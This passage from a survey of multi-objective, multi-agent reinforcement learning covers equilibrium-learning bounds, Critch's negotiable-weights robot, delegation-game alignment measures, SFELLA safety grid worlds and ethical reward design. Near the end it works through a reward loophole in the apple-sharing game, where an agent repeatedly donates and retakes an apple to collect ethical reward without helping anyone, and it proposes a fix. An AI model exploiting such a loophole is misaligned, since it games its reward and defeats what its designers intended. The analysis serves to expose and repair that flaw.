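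One model can serve all weights because the error in a weighted average of estimates is never larger than the largest error among them, so a model that is accurate enough on each objective is accurate enough on every weighted average. Suppose the model's weighted score for any set of strategies is off by at most $\eta$. The computed strategies are an equilibrium in the model, so a deviation gains nothing there. Its true gain is therefore at most $2\eta$, because the scores before and after the deviation can each be off by $\eta$.

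Lin and colleagues' bound for one set of weights fixed in advance has the same order, so leaving the weights open adds little to the amount of data the guarantee requires, though that amount is already large. For 10 steps, 20 states, two players with four actions each, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives 256 million episodes before constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound also leaves out the computation needed to find the equilibria. The planning phase assumes a solver that returns an exact Nash equilibrium of any game, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for all games in which the players' interests partly conflict. PROSPER avoids the problem because its penalty lets us write down the opponent's best strategy directly. Lin and colleagues' algorithm can use an approximate solver, but the solver's error then adds to $\varepsilon$.

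### Experiments with the two-phase algorithm

Researchers often judge multi-objective learning by the agents' average utility, which can make an unstable strategy look good. In the original one-day contribution game with a weight of 0.6 on money, the average is highest when both neighbours contribute, but either would gain by keeping their money. Both keeping their money is stable but leaves each with a much lower score, so measuring only stability would hide how poor that result is.

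Lin and colleagues therefore report both the average utility and the gain from deviating. For each set of weights, they search for each player's best change of strategy and record the larger of the two gains. The search may miss a better deviation, so the true gains could be higher.

They tested the algorithm in four environments, each with two agents and two objectives:

- In Predator Prey, two predators share the reward for a capture, but each pays for its own movement. Small prey are close by, and a stag worth ten times as much is far away.
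- In Traffic Control, neighbouring signals trade throughput against fairness between queues. Keeping the main road green for 20 steps starts a wave of green lights that lets many more cars through.
- In Resource Race, the agents compete for red items near the start and blue ones in a far corner.
- In Negotiation, an agent that makes low demands for 12 rounds in a row builds a reputation that later benefits both sides.

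Lin and colleagues compared five methods: the full two-phase algorithm, a version that explored at random, a method that trained with equal weights throughout, and two methods that trained each agent separately on random weights, one with the exploration reward and one without. They ran each method with 10 random seeds and tested it on 60 sets of weights per seed. Each cell gives the average utility, followed by the average gain from deviating.

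| Method | Predator Prey | Traffic Control | Resource Race | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | 19.2; 10.5 | 15.0; 7.1 | 19.0; 3.1 | 77.9; 5.8 |
| Two-phase, random exploration | 3.4; 26.0 | 7.7; 14.2 | 9.2; 18.4 | 61.8; 18.8 |
| Equal weights | 4.4; 26.3 | 8.0; 13.7 | 9.0; 18.9 | 59.8; 20.6 |
| Separate training | 3.2; 25.5 | 8.1; 14.0 | 9.4; 18.1 | 61.9; 18.5 |
| Separate training with exploration reward | 2.1; 25.6 | 7.8; 13.9 | 13.2; 15.5 | 61.2; 20.3 |

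The two-phase algorithm had the highest utility and the smallest gain from deviating in every environment, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. It was still far from an equilibrium in some environments. In Predator Prey, a player could gain 10.5 by deviating, compared with an average utility of 19.2, and the gain for the worst set of weights was 43.4.

The environments also favour thorough exploration by design, because each contains a valuable option that agents rarely find by chance, such as the distant stag. Methods without the exploration reward reached these options in less than 0.05% of training episodes, compared with 30% to 48% for the two-phase algorithm. When Lin and colleagues made the options easy to reach, the algorithm's advantage disappeared. The results are good evidence for exploring before fixing the weights, but only for cases where important options are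 hard to find.

The gain from deviating matters most when the players have different owners. If one city runs both traffic signals, neither will switch to a selfish strategy unless the city programs it to, so the average may be the better measure.

### Shared test problems

Comparing such algorithms requires common test problems. MOMAland, the first public collection for games with several agents and several objectives, has more than ten environments. In one, drones must surround a target, staying close to it but not too close to one another. MOMAland includes learning methods for some settings, but Felten and colleagues say that other environments have no known solution concept. They found few methods for computing Pareto-Nash equilibria when each player has its own payoff vector and unknown preferences. The example they give works only for games with special structure, such as symmetric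 ones.

Felten and colleagues' verbal description of Pareto-Nash equilibrium is the usual one, in which each player's strategy is efficient given the other players' strategies. Their formal definition instead compares whole joint strategies. It excludes a joint strategy if another is at least as good for every player on every objective and better for some player on at least one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this excludes mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium, and keeps mutual cooperation, even though either prisoner would gain by defecting. An algorithm that searches for solutions meeting the formal definition may therefore find outcomes that are efficient for the group but not stable.

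### Teams that coordinate their weights

Wang and colleagues train teams whose members learn to weight the objectives differently from one another. Suppose two self-driving cars meet at a junction without signals. They may collide if both favour speed, or both wait if both favour safety. The team does better if one car favours speed and the other safety.

In PCMA, each agent has a planner that chooses weights based on what the agent can see, and a separate network that chooses actions given those weights. Training rewards the planners for raising the team's score and for choosing different weights from one another. The agents share information during training but act independently afterwards.

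Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three standard methods that used equal weights. In Cooperative Spread, where two agents must cover two landmarks, PCMA succeeded every time, while MAPPO, the best of the others, succeeded 80% of the time. The differences were often smaller. In one combat task from the video game StarCraft, PCMA and MAPPO both succeeded 97% of the time. In Escort, PCMA's average reward was 34.3 and MAPPO's was 33.7, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6. Each result comes from only three random seeds, so the small differences may well be noise. The tests measure the team's success, but not whether the agents strike a balance that an owner would choose.

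### Players with private weights

Players with different owners may not know one another's weights. *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and aims for a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as possible given what they know and the probabilities of what they don't know.

One of their theorems describes this concept as inapplicable when the players know only that the others' weights are uniformly random. That can't mean that no such equilibrium exists. In the one-day contribution game, suppose each neighbour's weight on money is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that neighbour knows it. A neighbour should contribute if their weight is below $1/(2+q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the other contributes. If both contribute whenever their weight is below a cut-off $t$, then $q=t$, and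 solving

$$t = \frac{1}{2+t}$$

gives $t=\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. Neither neighbour can gain by using a different rule, so this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Private weights may still make an equilibrium harder to learn.

Li and colleagues' method assumes that each player's weights depend on what that player observes, as when a traveller who is running late cares more about time than money. During training, a shared network takes everyone's observations, actions and weights as input and learns how much each player affects the others. Afterwards, each player acts on its own observations.

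In tests with 10 random seeds, this method had the highest average utility in all nine environments. In MOMAland's Catch, for example, it scored 528, against 398 for the best competing method and 161 for agents that learned using only their own weights. In six of the nine environments, it also had the largest *hypervolume*, a measure of how much of the space of payoff vectors the solutions dominate. Neither measure shows whether a player could gain by deviating, so the experiments don't establish that the method finds equilibria.

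### Strategies with formal guarantees

Engineers who need a guarantee that holds whatever the environment does can use *formal synthesis*. They specify the rules of the game and a required level for each objective, such as reaching a charging station with a probability of at least 0.9. An algorithm then tries to construct a strategy that provably meets these requirements. The usual model is a *stochastic game* in which each state belongs to the controller, an opponent or chance.

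Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm in 2013 for approximating the front of levels that a controller can guarantee. For each state, it computes the set of levels that the controller can guarantee within one step, then two steps, and so on. In its own states, the controller can use any successor's set or mix them. In the opponent's states, it can guarantee only levels that belong to every successor's set. In chance states, the algorithm averages the successors' sets, weighted by their probabilities.

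Suppose the delivery robot sees the traffic before choosing how to drive. If an opponent picks the traffic, the robot can guarantee only levels it can reach in both light and heavy traffic, so the highest level it can guarantee on both objectives is 1.5. If a fair coin flip determines the traffic, the robot can average (2, 2) in light traffic and (1.5, 1.5) in heavy traffic, which guarantees an expected 1.75 on both.

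*Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) describes two difficulties that arise with several objectives. First, the controller may be able to get as close as it likes to some levels without having a strategy that reaches them. Second, the controller may be unable to guarantee some levels even approximately, although no single opponent strategy prevents them. The second difficulty resembles the failure of the minimax theorem for payoff vectors.

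Exact computation is also harder with several objectives. With one objective, the game's value is a multiple of a fraction that one can calculate from the rules, so a close enough approximation is enough to determine it exactly. *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (2019) reports that, when the controller has to reach three or more targets, nobody knows whether finitely many points are enough to describe the front, so the paper's algorithm approximates it.

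The resulting strategies may need a lot of memory. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (2021) studies controllers that must meet at least one of several requirements, and builds strategies that keep a vector in memory as the game proceeds. Even a controller that only had to remember which of ten places it had visited would need to distinguish $2^{10}=1{,}024$ cases in every state.

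### Obstacles to larger games

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Two players with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such players have almost 10 million. The bound for the two-phase algorithm grows in proportion to this number. Lin and colleagues describe a version that uses neural networks to handle larger games, but they leave guarantees for such networks to future work.

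Extra objectives barely affect the two-phase bound, but they make the results much harder to explore. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1, a player with two objectives has 11 possible sets of weights, and a player with five has 1,001. Two players with five objectives each then have about a million combinations, and each requires its own equilibrium. Someone with only a rough idea of the weights could narrow down the combinations, but would still have to choose which ones to examine.

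Even with known weights, the players may have to choose among several equilibria. In the one-day contribution game with a weight of 0.4 on money, only the first neighbour contributes in one equilibrium, and only the second does in another. Suppose each neighbour runs a correct solver separately, and each solver returns the equilibrium in which the other neighbour contributes. Both then keep their money and score 0.4, less than either would get in any equilibrium. A shared solver would prevent this, but the neighbours would first have to agree on which equilibrium it should return.

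## Acting for several people who hold different beliefs

An agent's objectives may belong to different *principals*, the people or groups it acts for. For example, a couple might share a household robot, or two countries a powerful AI system. If the principals agree about the facts, Harsanyi's theorem supports giving each principal's utility a fixed weight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that if they disagree, fixed weights can rule out policies that every principal would prefer.

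### A cake and a bet

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's camera will register the cake as red or green, and neither owner cares which. Suppose Alice puts the chance of red at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.3. (Critch gives Bob 0.1, which makes the example symmetric.)

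If the robot always halves the cake, each owner gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects 0.7 × 30 = 21 by his, so both prefer this policy to halving.

A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, then once the robot has seen the colour, giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Halving scores highest if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but one owner would still get at most half. So with any fixed weights, at least one owner expects no more than 20.

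### How the weights shift

Efficiency here means Pareto efficiency across the principals, with each judging the robot's policy by their own beliefs. Because the robot can choose between policies by lottery, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, as in the weighting theorem. With one signal $o$, after which the robot takes action $a_o$, the sum is

$$\sum_o \Big[w_1P_1(o)\,E_1(U_1\mid o,a_o)+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2(U_2\mid o,a_o)\Big],$$

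where $P_j$ and $E_j$ are principal $j$'s probabilities and expectations. The robot can pick a different action for each signal, so it should maximise each bracket separately. After seeing $o$, it therefore acts as if principal $j$'s weight were $w_jP_j(o)$.

Over many steps, the weights change after each new signal according to

$$w_j^{t+1}=\frac{w_j^{t}\,P_j(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{\sum_k w_k^{t}\,P_k(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)},$$

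where $h_t$ is the record of signals and actions so far. At each step the robot takes the action that maximises

$$\sum_j w_j^{t}\,E_j(U_j\mid h_t,a),$$

assuming that it will follow the same rule later. One can compute the policy by working backwards from the last step. Any policy that follows this rule from positive starting weights is efficient. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, also allow a starting weight of zero, but zero weights again secure only the weak version of efficiency.

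If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the calculation for the cake is as follows.

| | Alice | Bob | Ratio of weights | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1:1 | |
| Red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 3:1 | All to Alice |
| Green | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 1:7 | All to Bob |

The robot gives the whole cake to a person who has more than two-thirds of the weight, and with either colour, one person does. If the principals agreed on every probability, their weights would all change by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights would stay constant and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

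The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The robot behaves as if a hidden coin toss had decided both whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility it should maximise, and as if the signals were evidence about the result. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction. If Bob predicts the colour of a cake well, the robot gives his wishes more weight only because the owners would have agreed to this beforehand, not because his wishes have become more important.

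### Why both accept it in advance

Both owners expect to gain influence, although their shares of the weight always add up to 100%. By Alice's beliefs, her average share after the signal is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 69%. By Bob's beliefs, his average share is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also about 69%.

Gaining influence on average doesn't guarantee a better deal than halving the cake. If Bob put the chance of red at 0.5, equal starting weights would lead the robot to halve a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect only 18, so she would rather the robot always halved the cake. Starting weights of 10:9 in her favour make the robot indifferent between halving a red cake and giving it all to her. If it gives her all of a red cake one time in three, she expects 21 and Bob expects about 21.7, so both do better than if it always halved the cake. The owners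 therefore have to bargain over the starting weights and sometimes over how to break ties. Critch notes that requiring efficiency isn't enough to settle these choices, since ignoring one owner completely can also be efficient.

### The position of the loser

The obvious objection is that this rule is a bet between the owners, and the loser may end up with almost no influence. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, and Alice and Bob never revise their probabilities. If nine of the first ten cakes look red, the weights become $3^9:7$, or about 2,800 to 1. An owner who learns from the signals loses influence more slowly, because the rule uses each owner's latest predictions. But an owner who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

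Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, observed both kinds of loss in a small simulation of an agent on a grid with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach the first goal and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five failed. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off for the second goal but turned towards the first after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiplied it by about 6. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight immediately fell to zero.

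Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the losing principal would expect from the rest of each run. In the first world, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the other, the first principal expected little after one move. They acknowledge that losers may be tempted to end the cooperation at this point. Critch and Russell likewise say that the principals must remain willing to honour the deal once its implicit bets are settled. They hope that countries will share an AI system instead of racing to build separate ones, but a country that has lost most of its influence may be hard to hold to such a deal.

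A defender can reply that the utilities already reflect how much each owner dislikes losing. If half a cake were worth 28 instead of 20, the robot would give someone the whole cake only when that person had more than 28/30 of the weight. Neither colour would give anyone that much weight, so the robot would always halve the cake. The owners could also set a minimum weight of, say, 40% each, but then the robot would again always halve the cake, and both owners would give up a gain they expected. The defender's reply is a good answer to the complaint that a bet is unfair in itself, but it doesn't deal with a loser who can walk away.

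A more serious problem is that the owners can't both be right. If the true chance of red is 0.6, the bet gives Alice 18 and Bob 12 on average, while halving would have given them 20 each. The policy is therefore efficient under the owners' beliefs but dominated under the true probability. The robot also keeps using each owner's beliefs to decide what is good for that owner. If Alice wrongly believes that a medicine will help her, the robot counts giving it to her as a benefit, even if Bob correctly believes it would harm her.

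Critch's assumptions limit this problem but don't remove it. Alice and Bob must each know what the other believes and still see no reason to change their minds. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should learn from it before betting against him, and Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for the information. But people who have shared all their evidence can still be overconfident, and under the rule their overconfidence leads to larger bets.

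The principals may also lie about their beliefs. In the cake example, if Alice claims that the chance of red is 0.62, the weights become 0.62:0.30 after red, which still gets her the whole cake, and 0.38:0.70 after green, which now gets her half. By her true beliefs she expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation falls from 21 to 14. The rule therefore leaves a motive to lie, although a NeurIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought it removed that motive because an accurate model of the world gives a principal more influence. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. Another reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours the other side.

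### Separate agents for separate principals

Alice and Bob could instead each send their own agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this arrangement as a *delegation game*, in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. Every outcome gives each agent and each principal a payoff, and a principal's payoff may differ from their agent's.

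In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront road 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers its value by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road.

| | Autobahn | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the passengers' payoffs are the same as the cars'. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. If one car took the beachfront road, the average would be 4, the highest any combination of routes can give. If each passenger could have their favourite outcome at the same time, the average would be 6, which Sourbut and colleagues call the *ideal* welfare.

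### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues separate what the agents want (alignment) from how well they pursue it (capability), and measure each for individual agents and for the group.

*Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Since the same preferences can appear on different scales, one first shifts and rescales each list of payoffs to a standard form. In the experiments, this means subtracting the average over all outcomes and dividing by the length $m_i$ of the resulting vector. If $v_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are the standardised payoffs of agent $i$ and its principal, then

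$$\text{IA}_i = 1-\tfrac12\|\hat v_i-v_i\|.$$

This is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Uncorrelated preferences score about 0.29, so it isn't a percentage of agreement.

*Individual capability* measures where an agent's strategy falls between its worst possible response (0) and its best (1), given what the others do. A car that takes the autobahn nine times in ten has a capability of 0.9.

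*Collective alignment* compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff:

$$\text{CA}=1-\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\|\mu-v_i\|, \qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_i m_iv_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. For the two cars it is about 0.35.

*Collective capability* measures how much better the agents do together than in the worst equilibrium. Let $w_\star$ be the highest possible average payoff, $w_0$ the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\varepsilon$ the average in the worst outcome consistent with the agents' individual capabilities. The agents have collective capability CC if they always achieve at least

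$$w_\varepsilon+\text{CC}\,(w_\star-w_0).$$

With perfect individual capability, two cars score 0 if both take the autobahn and 1 if they toss a coin to decide which one takes it and keep to the result. The measure doesn't depend on how agents cooperate, so it covers promises, communication and shared norms.

### Why aligned agents can still fail their principals

If each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma sends a perfectly aligned and capable agent, both agents defect. Sourbut and colleagues show that, with suitable payoffs, the welfare lost can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the ideal and the worst welfare. Aligning each agent better with its own principal can't help, because each agent already does what is best for its principal given the other's choice.

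Making the agents' interests similar isn't enough either. Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one. If the amounts differ, whoever named less also gets a small bonus, which is taken from the other player. In the usual version, the amounts run from 2 to 100 and the bonus is 2. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they want nearly the same thing. Yet each gains by naming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, when they could have had 100 each. As the number of possible amounts grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range.

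Even agents that cooperate perfectly may weigh their principals wrongly. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents agree to divide a cake so as to maximise the sum of their own payoffs, but Alice's agent records her utilities on a scale three times as large. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 90, while halving it scores 60 + 20 = 80, so the agents give her all of it. The principals' total utility is 30 instead of 40. Individual alignment is still 1 for both agents, because it doesn't depend on scale. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of *calibration*, and prove that without calibration, perfect cooperation by aligned agents guarantees only a Pareto-efficient outcome for the principals.

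### The bound on lost welfare

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below its maximum. With $n$ principals, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\text{IA}_i)+r\big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon)+(1-\text{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R.$$

The first term covers misalignment between agents and principals. $\hat m_i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences, and $K$ depends on the measure of distance and equals 1 for ordinary length. The bracket covers mistakes by individual agents and failures to cooperate, and $r$ converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The remainder $R$ covers poor calibration, and is zero if all the agents use the same scale relative to their principals or all want the same thing.

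For the two cars, only the cooperation term remains, and with CC = 0 it equals 4 − 3 = 1, exactly the loss. The bound is much less informative when alignment is imperfect. If each car's alignment fell to 0.9, the first term alone would allow a loss of 1.7, and average payoffs in this game only range from 0 to 4.

A second bound limits the gap between the ideal welfare and the best achievable welfare to $(K/n)\sum_i m_i(1-\text{CA})$. For the cars, the bound is about 2.8 and the actual gap is 6 − 4 = 2. Coordination can't close that gap, because both passengers want the autobahn to themselves.

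Individual mistakes can also compound. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but agents that each respond almost optimally to the other can still end up close to the worst outcome.

### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, set three of the measures to 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games for each value. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

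These experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it. Sourbut and colleagues listed the outcomes compatible with each level of capability and averaged the principals' payoffs over them, without training any agents. By construction, higher collective capability removed the outcomes that were worst for the agents. They also considered only pure strategies, because no available solver could find all the approximate equilibria in mixed strategies for large games.

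In a separate test on 100 random games of each size, they estimated alignment far more accurately than capability from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Capability is harder to estimate because it requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and capable agents rarely produce the worse outcomes needed for the comparison. It also requires observing the agents both alone and together, since an agent that does well alone may cooperate badly.

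## Experiments in training agents on several values

Sourbut and colleagues calculated how well agents would serve their principals if aligned, but did not train any. Most experiments that train agents on several values use small simulated worlds, where researchers can define the values exactly and count the harm afterwards.

### A soft version of max-min

Max-min attends only to the lowest score, while a threshold rule ignores further gains in safety once safety reaches its minimum. SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion", is a compromise between these rules and a plain sum. It transforms each objective's score $x_i$ and adds the results:

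$$g(x)=\sum_i f(x_i), \qquad f(x_i)=\begin{cases}\ln(x_i+1) & \text{if } x_i>0,\\ 1-e^{-x_i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Losses therefore count for much more than gains. A loss of 1 on one objective cancels a gain of about 4.6 on another, and a loss of 2 cancels a gain of about 594. The agent applies the function to its estimates of average totals, as in SER.

SFELLA was tested in four grid worlds. In BreakableBottles, an agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. If it carries both at once, it may drop one at each step, and a dropped bottle breaks. The agent receives one reward for quick delivery and a separate safety score that falls when a bottle lands on the floor. Its performance was measured by a third score that it did not receive, the delivery reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the floor. UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops.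 In Doors, the quickest route leaves doors open behind the agent, and in Sokoban, the quickest route leaves a box permanently stuck in a corner.

The designers trained each type of agent 100 times on each task, for 5,000 episodes, and then tested it for another 100 episodes. They compared SFELLA with an equally weighted sum and with a rule that puts a safety threshold ahead of everything else. They also repeated the training with the safety score multiplied by various factors. For the weighted sum, multiplying the safety score by 100 is the same as weighting safety 100 to 1. The table gives the average hidden score after training, with the average during training in brackets.

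| Task | Equal weights | Safety weighted 100 to 1 | Safety threshold | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 27.4 (1.5) | 36.0 (6.1) | 36.0 (1.8) | 36.0 (6.5) |
| UnbreakableBottles | 43.7 (28.8) | 43.6 (27.4) | 43.6 (27.1) | 43.6 (28.0) |
| Doors | 25.0 (−0.5) | 43.0 (4.0) | 43.0 (3.9) | 43.0 (4.4) |
| Sokoban | −4.0 (−15.0) | 40.0 (10.9) | 40.0 (10.8) | 4.4 (−10.3) |

SFELLA's main advantage over the threshold was faster learning in BreakableBottles. An agent with a threshold gives delivery almost no weight until it has met the safety requirement, so early accidents can leave it stuck. SFELLA always gives delivery some weight. In Sokoban, however, SFELLA usually failed. The safe route scores 40 and the unsafe one −4, so its average of 4.4 corresponds to taking the safe route about 19% of the time.

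The results are weaker evidence against weighted sums than the comparison with equal weights suggests. With safety weighted 100 to 1, a plain sum did as well as the threshold on every task after training, and slightly better during training. That weight had to be found by trying several, but the threshold was also already tuned to these tasks.

Another experiment shows why SFELLA was designed to keep rewarding further gains. An agent collects food, drink and gold from different tiles, and collecting one resource usually uses up others. The experiment compared SFELLA with an older function, $-e^{-x}$, which never rises above zero however much the agent has. When each visit to the gold tile yielded 1.6 units, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps there and the other agent spent 40. The SFELLA agent therefore collected about 413 units of gold, compared with 64, but slightly less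 food and drink. With the older function, the agent even visited the gold tile less often once gold became very plentiful, because extra gold was then worth almost nothing to it while hunger and thirst still mattered.

### Values that are missing from the list

None of these rules protects a value that the designer leaves out. The bottle experiments come close to testing this, because dividing the safety score by 100 almost removes safety from the agents' objectives. All three methods then scored 25 in Doors and −4 in Sokoban, the scores for leaving the doors open and trapping the box. The agents were no worse at balancing their objectives, but safety now had almost no weight.

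SFELLA's designers suggest that having several objectives might still help with a related problem, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a rule doesn't let any one objective dominate, the agent optimizes each measure less strongly. The idea is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Any benefit would also depend on the listed objectives being related to the missing one. For example, rewards for food and drink would give an agent no reason to close a door.

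### Choosing weights that make ethical behaviour pay

With several agents, the designer also has to consider what each will do in response to the others. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, approach this by designing the rewards so that ordinary learning leads to ethical behaviour. Each agent $i$ has an individual reward $R_{0,i}$ and an ethical reward $R_{e,i}$, which penalises wrongdoing and pays for praiseworthy acts. The agents then learn from the single reward

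$$R_i = R_{0,i} + w\,R_{e,i},$$

with the same weight $w$ for everyone. The aim is to find a weight for which every Nash equilibrium is ethical, and in which agents pursue their own goals only as far as ethical behaviour allows.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists if each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do and, among the ethical policies, best for the agent's own goals. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and each unethical one becomes worse for the agent than the ethical policy once the weight passes some threshold. The designer needs a weight above the largest threshold.

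In the contribution game, for example, a neighbour who contributes adds one contributor and loses at most 2 units of money. If the ethical objective is the number of contributors, any weight above 2 on that objective makes contributing the best choice whatever the other neighbour does.

The proof doesn't cover cases where the right action depends on what others do. If two cars meet at a junction and exactly one should wait, neither has a policy that is best in all circumstances. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also note that nobody has a general way to test whether a Markov game has an equilibrium of the required kind.

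In the game used to illustrate the method, two agents walk to their destinations and one finds rubbish in its way. An agent receives 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. Pushing the rubbish onto the other agent gives an ethical reward of −10, and putting it in a bin gives 10. Finding the weight involves comparing using the bin with the next most ethical policy, which is to move the rubbish aside without hitting anyone. Each pair below gives an agent's individual and ethical returns, with later rewards discounted.

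| | Uses the bin | Moves the rubbish aside | Weight at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left agent | (−0.59, 2.4) | (0.59, 0) | 0.49 |
| Right agent | (0.59, 2.4) | (2.27, 0) | 0.70 |

The agent on the right gives up more by making the detour because its walk is shorter. A common weight has to satisfy both agents, so the researchers used 0.71. Both agents learned to use the bin. Compared with the uncivil policy, their individual rewards fell by 6% and their ethical rewards rose by 200%, which presumably means from −5 to 5 per episode. The loss in individual reward is small because the detour is short, and a longer detour would have required a larger weight.

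### Sharing apples

The same approach works less exactly in larger games. In the Gathering Game, agents move around a grid and collect apples. In an ethical version, each agent also needs a certain number of apples to survive, some agents are better at collecting than others, and agents can share apples through a donation box. In a small test with two agents on a 3-by-4 grid, the agents learned to donate their surplus and to take apples when they needed them, so both survived.

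*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) extended this to five agents on a 16-by-32 map, where each sees only the 9-by-9 area around it. Two are efficient collectors, and each agent needs 15 apples. An agent loses 1 per step until it has enough, gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each donation. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating after reaching 15 apples and −1 for taking from the box without needing to.

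An exact calculation is impractical at this size, so the researchers train neural networks instead. They first use a very large ethical weight to produce a reference set of ethical policies. Then they train with a weight of zero and calculate the weight at which each agent would do equally well under either policy:

$$w=\frac{V_0^{\text{selfish}}-V_0^{\text{ethical}}}{V_e^{\text{ethical}}-V_e^{\text{selfish}}},$$

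where $V_0$ and $V_e$ are the agent's individual and ethical returns. They take the largest value across the agents, add a small margin, train again, and repeat until the agents behave like the reference. The method no longer comes with a guarantee, because the networks may not reach an equilibrium.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report these returns for one agent:

| Ethical weight during training | Individual return | Ethical return |
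|---|---|---|
| 0 | −170.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | −180.3 | 20.7 |
| Very large | −250.1 | 20.1 |

Training with a weight of 1.6 gave this agent almost all of its ethical return and lowered its individual return by about 10 points. The very large weight lowered individual return by another 70 points without raising ethical return, so for this agent the moderate weight was better on both objectives. That supports the researchers' preference for the smallest weight that works. However, the value of 1.6 doesn't follow from the figures. Putting the agent's returns into the formula gives about 4.1, and the method should choose a weight at least as large as the highest value the formula gives for any agent.

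An agent might also exploit a mistake in one objective, such as the reward for donating. Suppose an agent with exactly 15 apples counts as having reached the threshold. It can donate one apple, which leaves it with 14, and then take the apple back without a penalty because it is now below the threshold. With a weight of 1.6, the donation earns 1.12 in weighted ethical reward. Losing and regaining the apple cancel out, and a step spent below the threshold reduces the reward by at most 1, so the agent gains at least 0.12 each time without helping anyone. With a weight of 100, it would gain at least 69.

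Rewarding only donations that leave the agent with at least 15 apples would remove this loophole. The individual reward also partly limits the problem, since pointless donations reduce the agent's total reward when the ethical weight is low. But this protection disappears as the weight rises, so a designer who raises the weight as a precaution also increases the reward for exploiting the loophole.

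### Equality in the prisoner's dilemma

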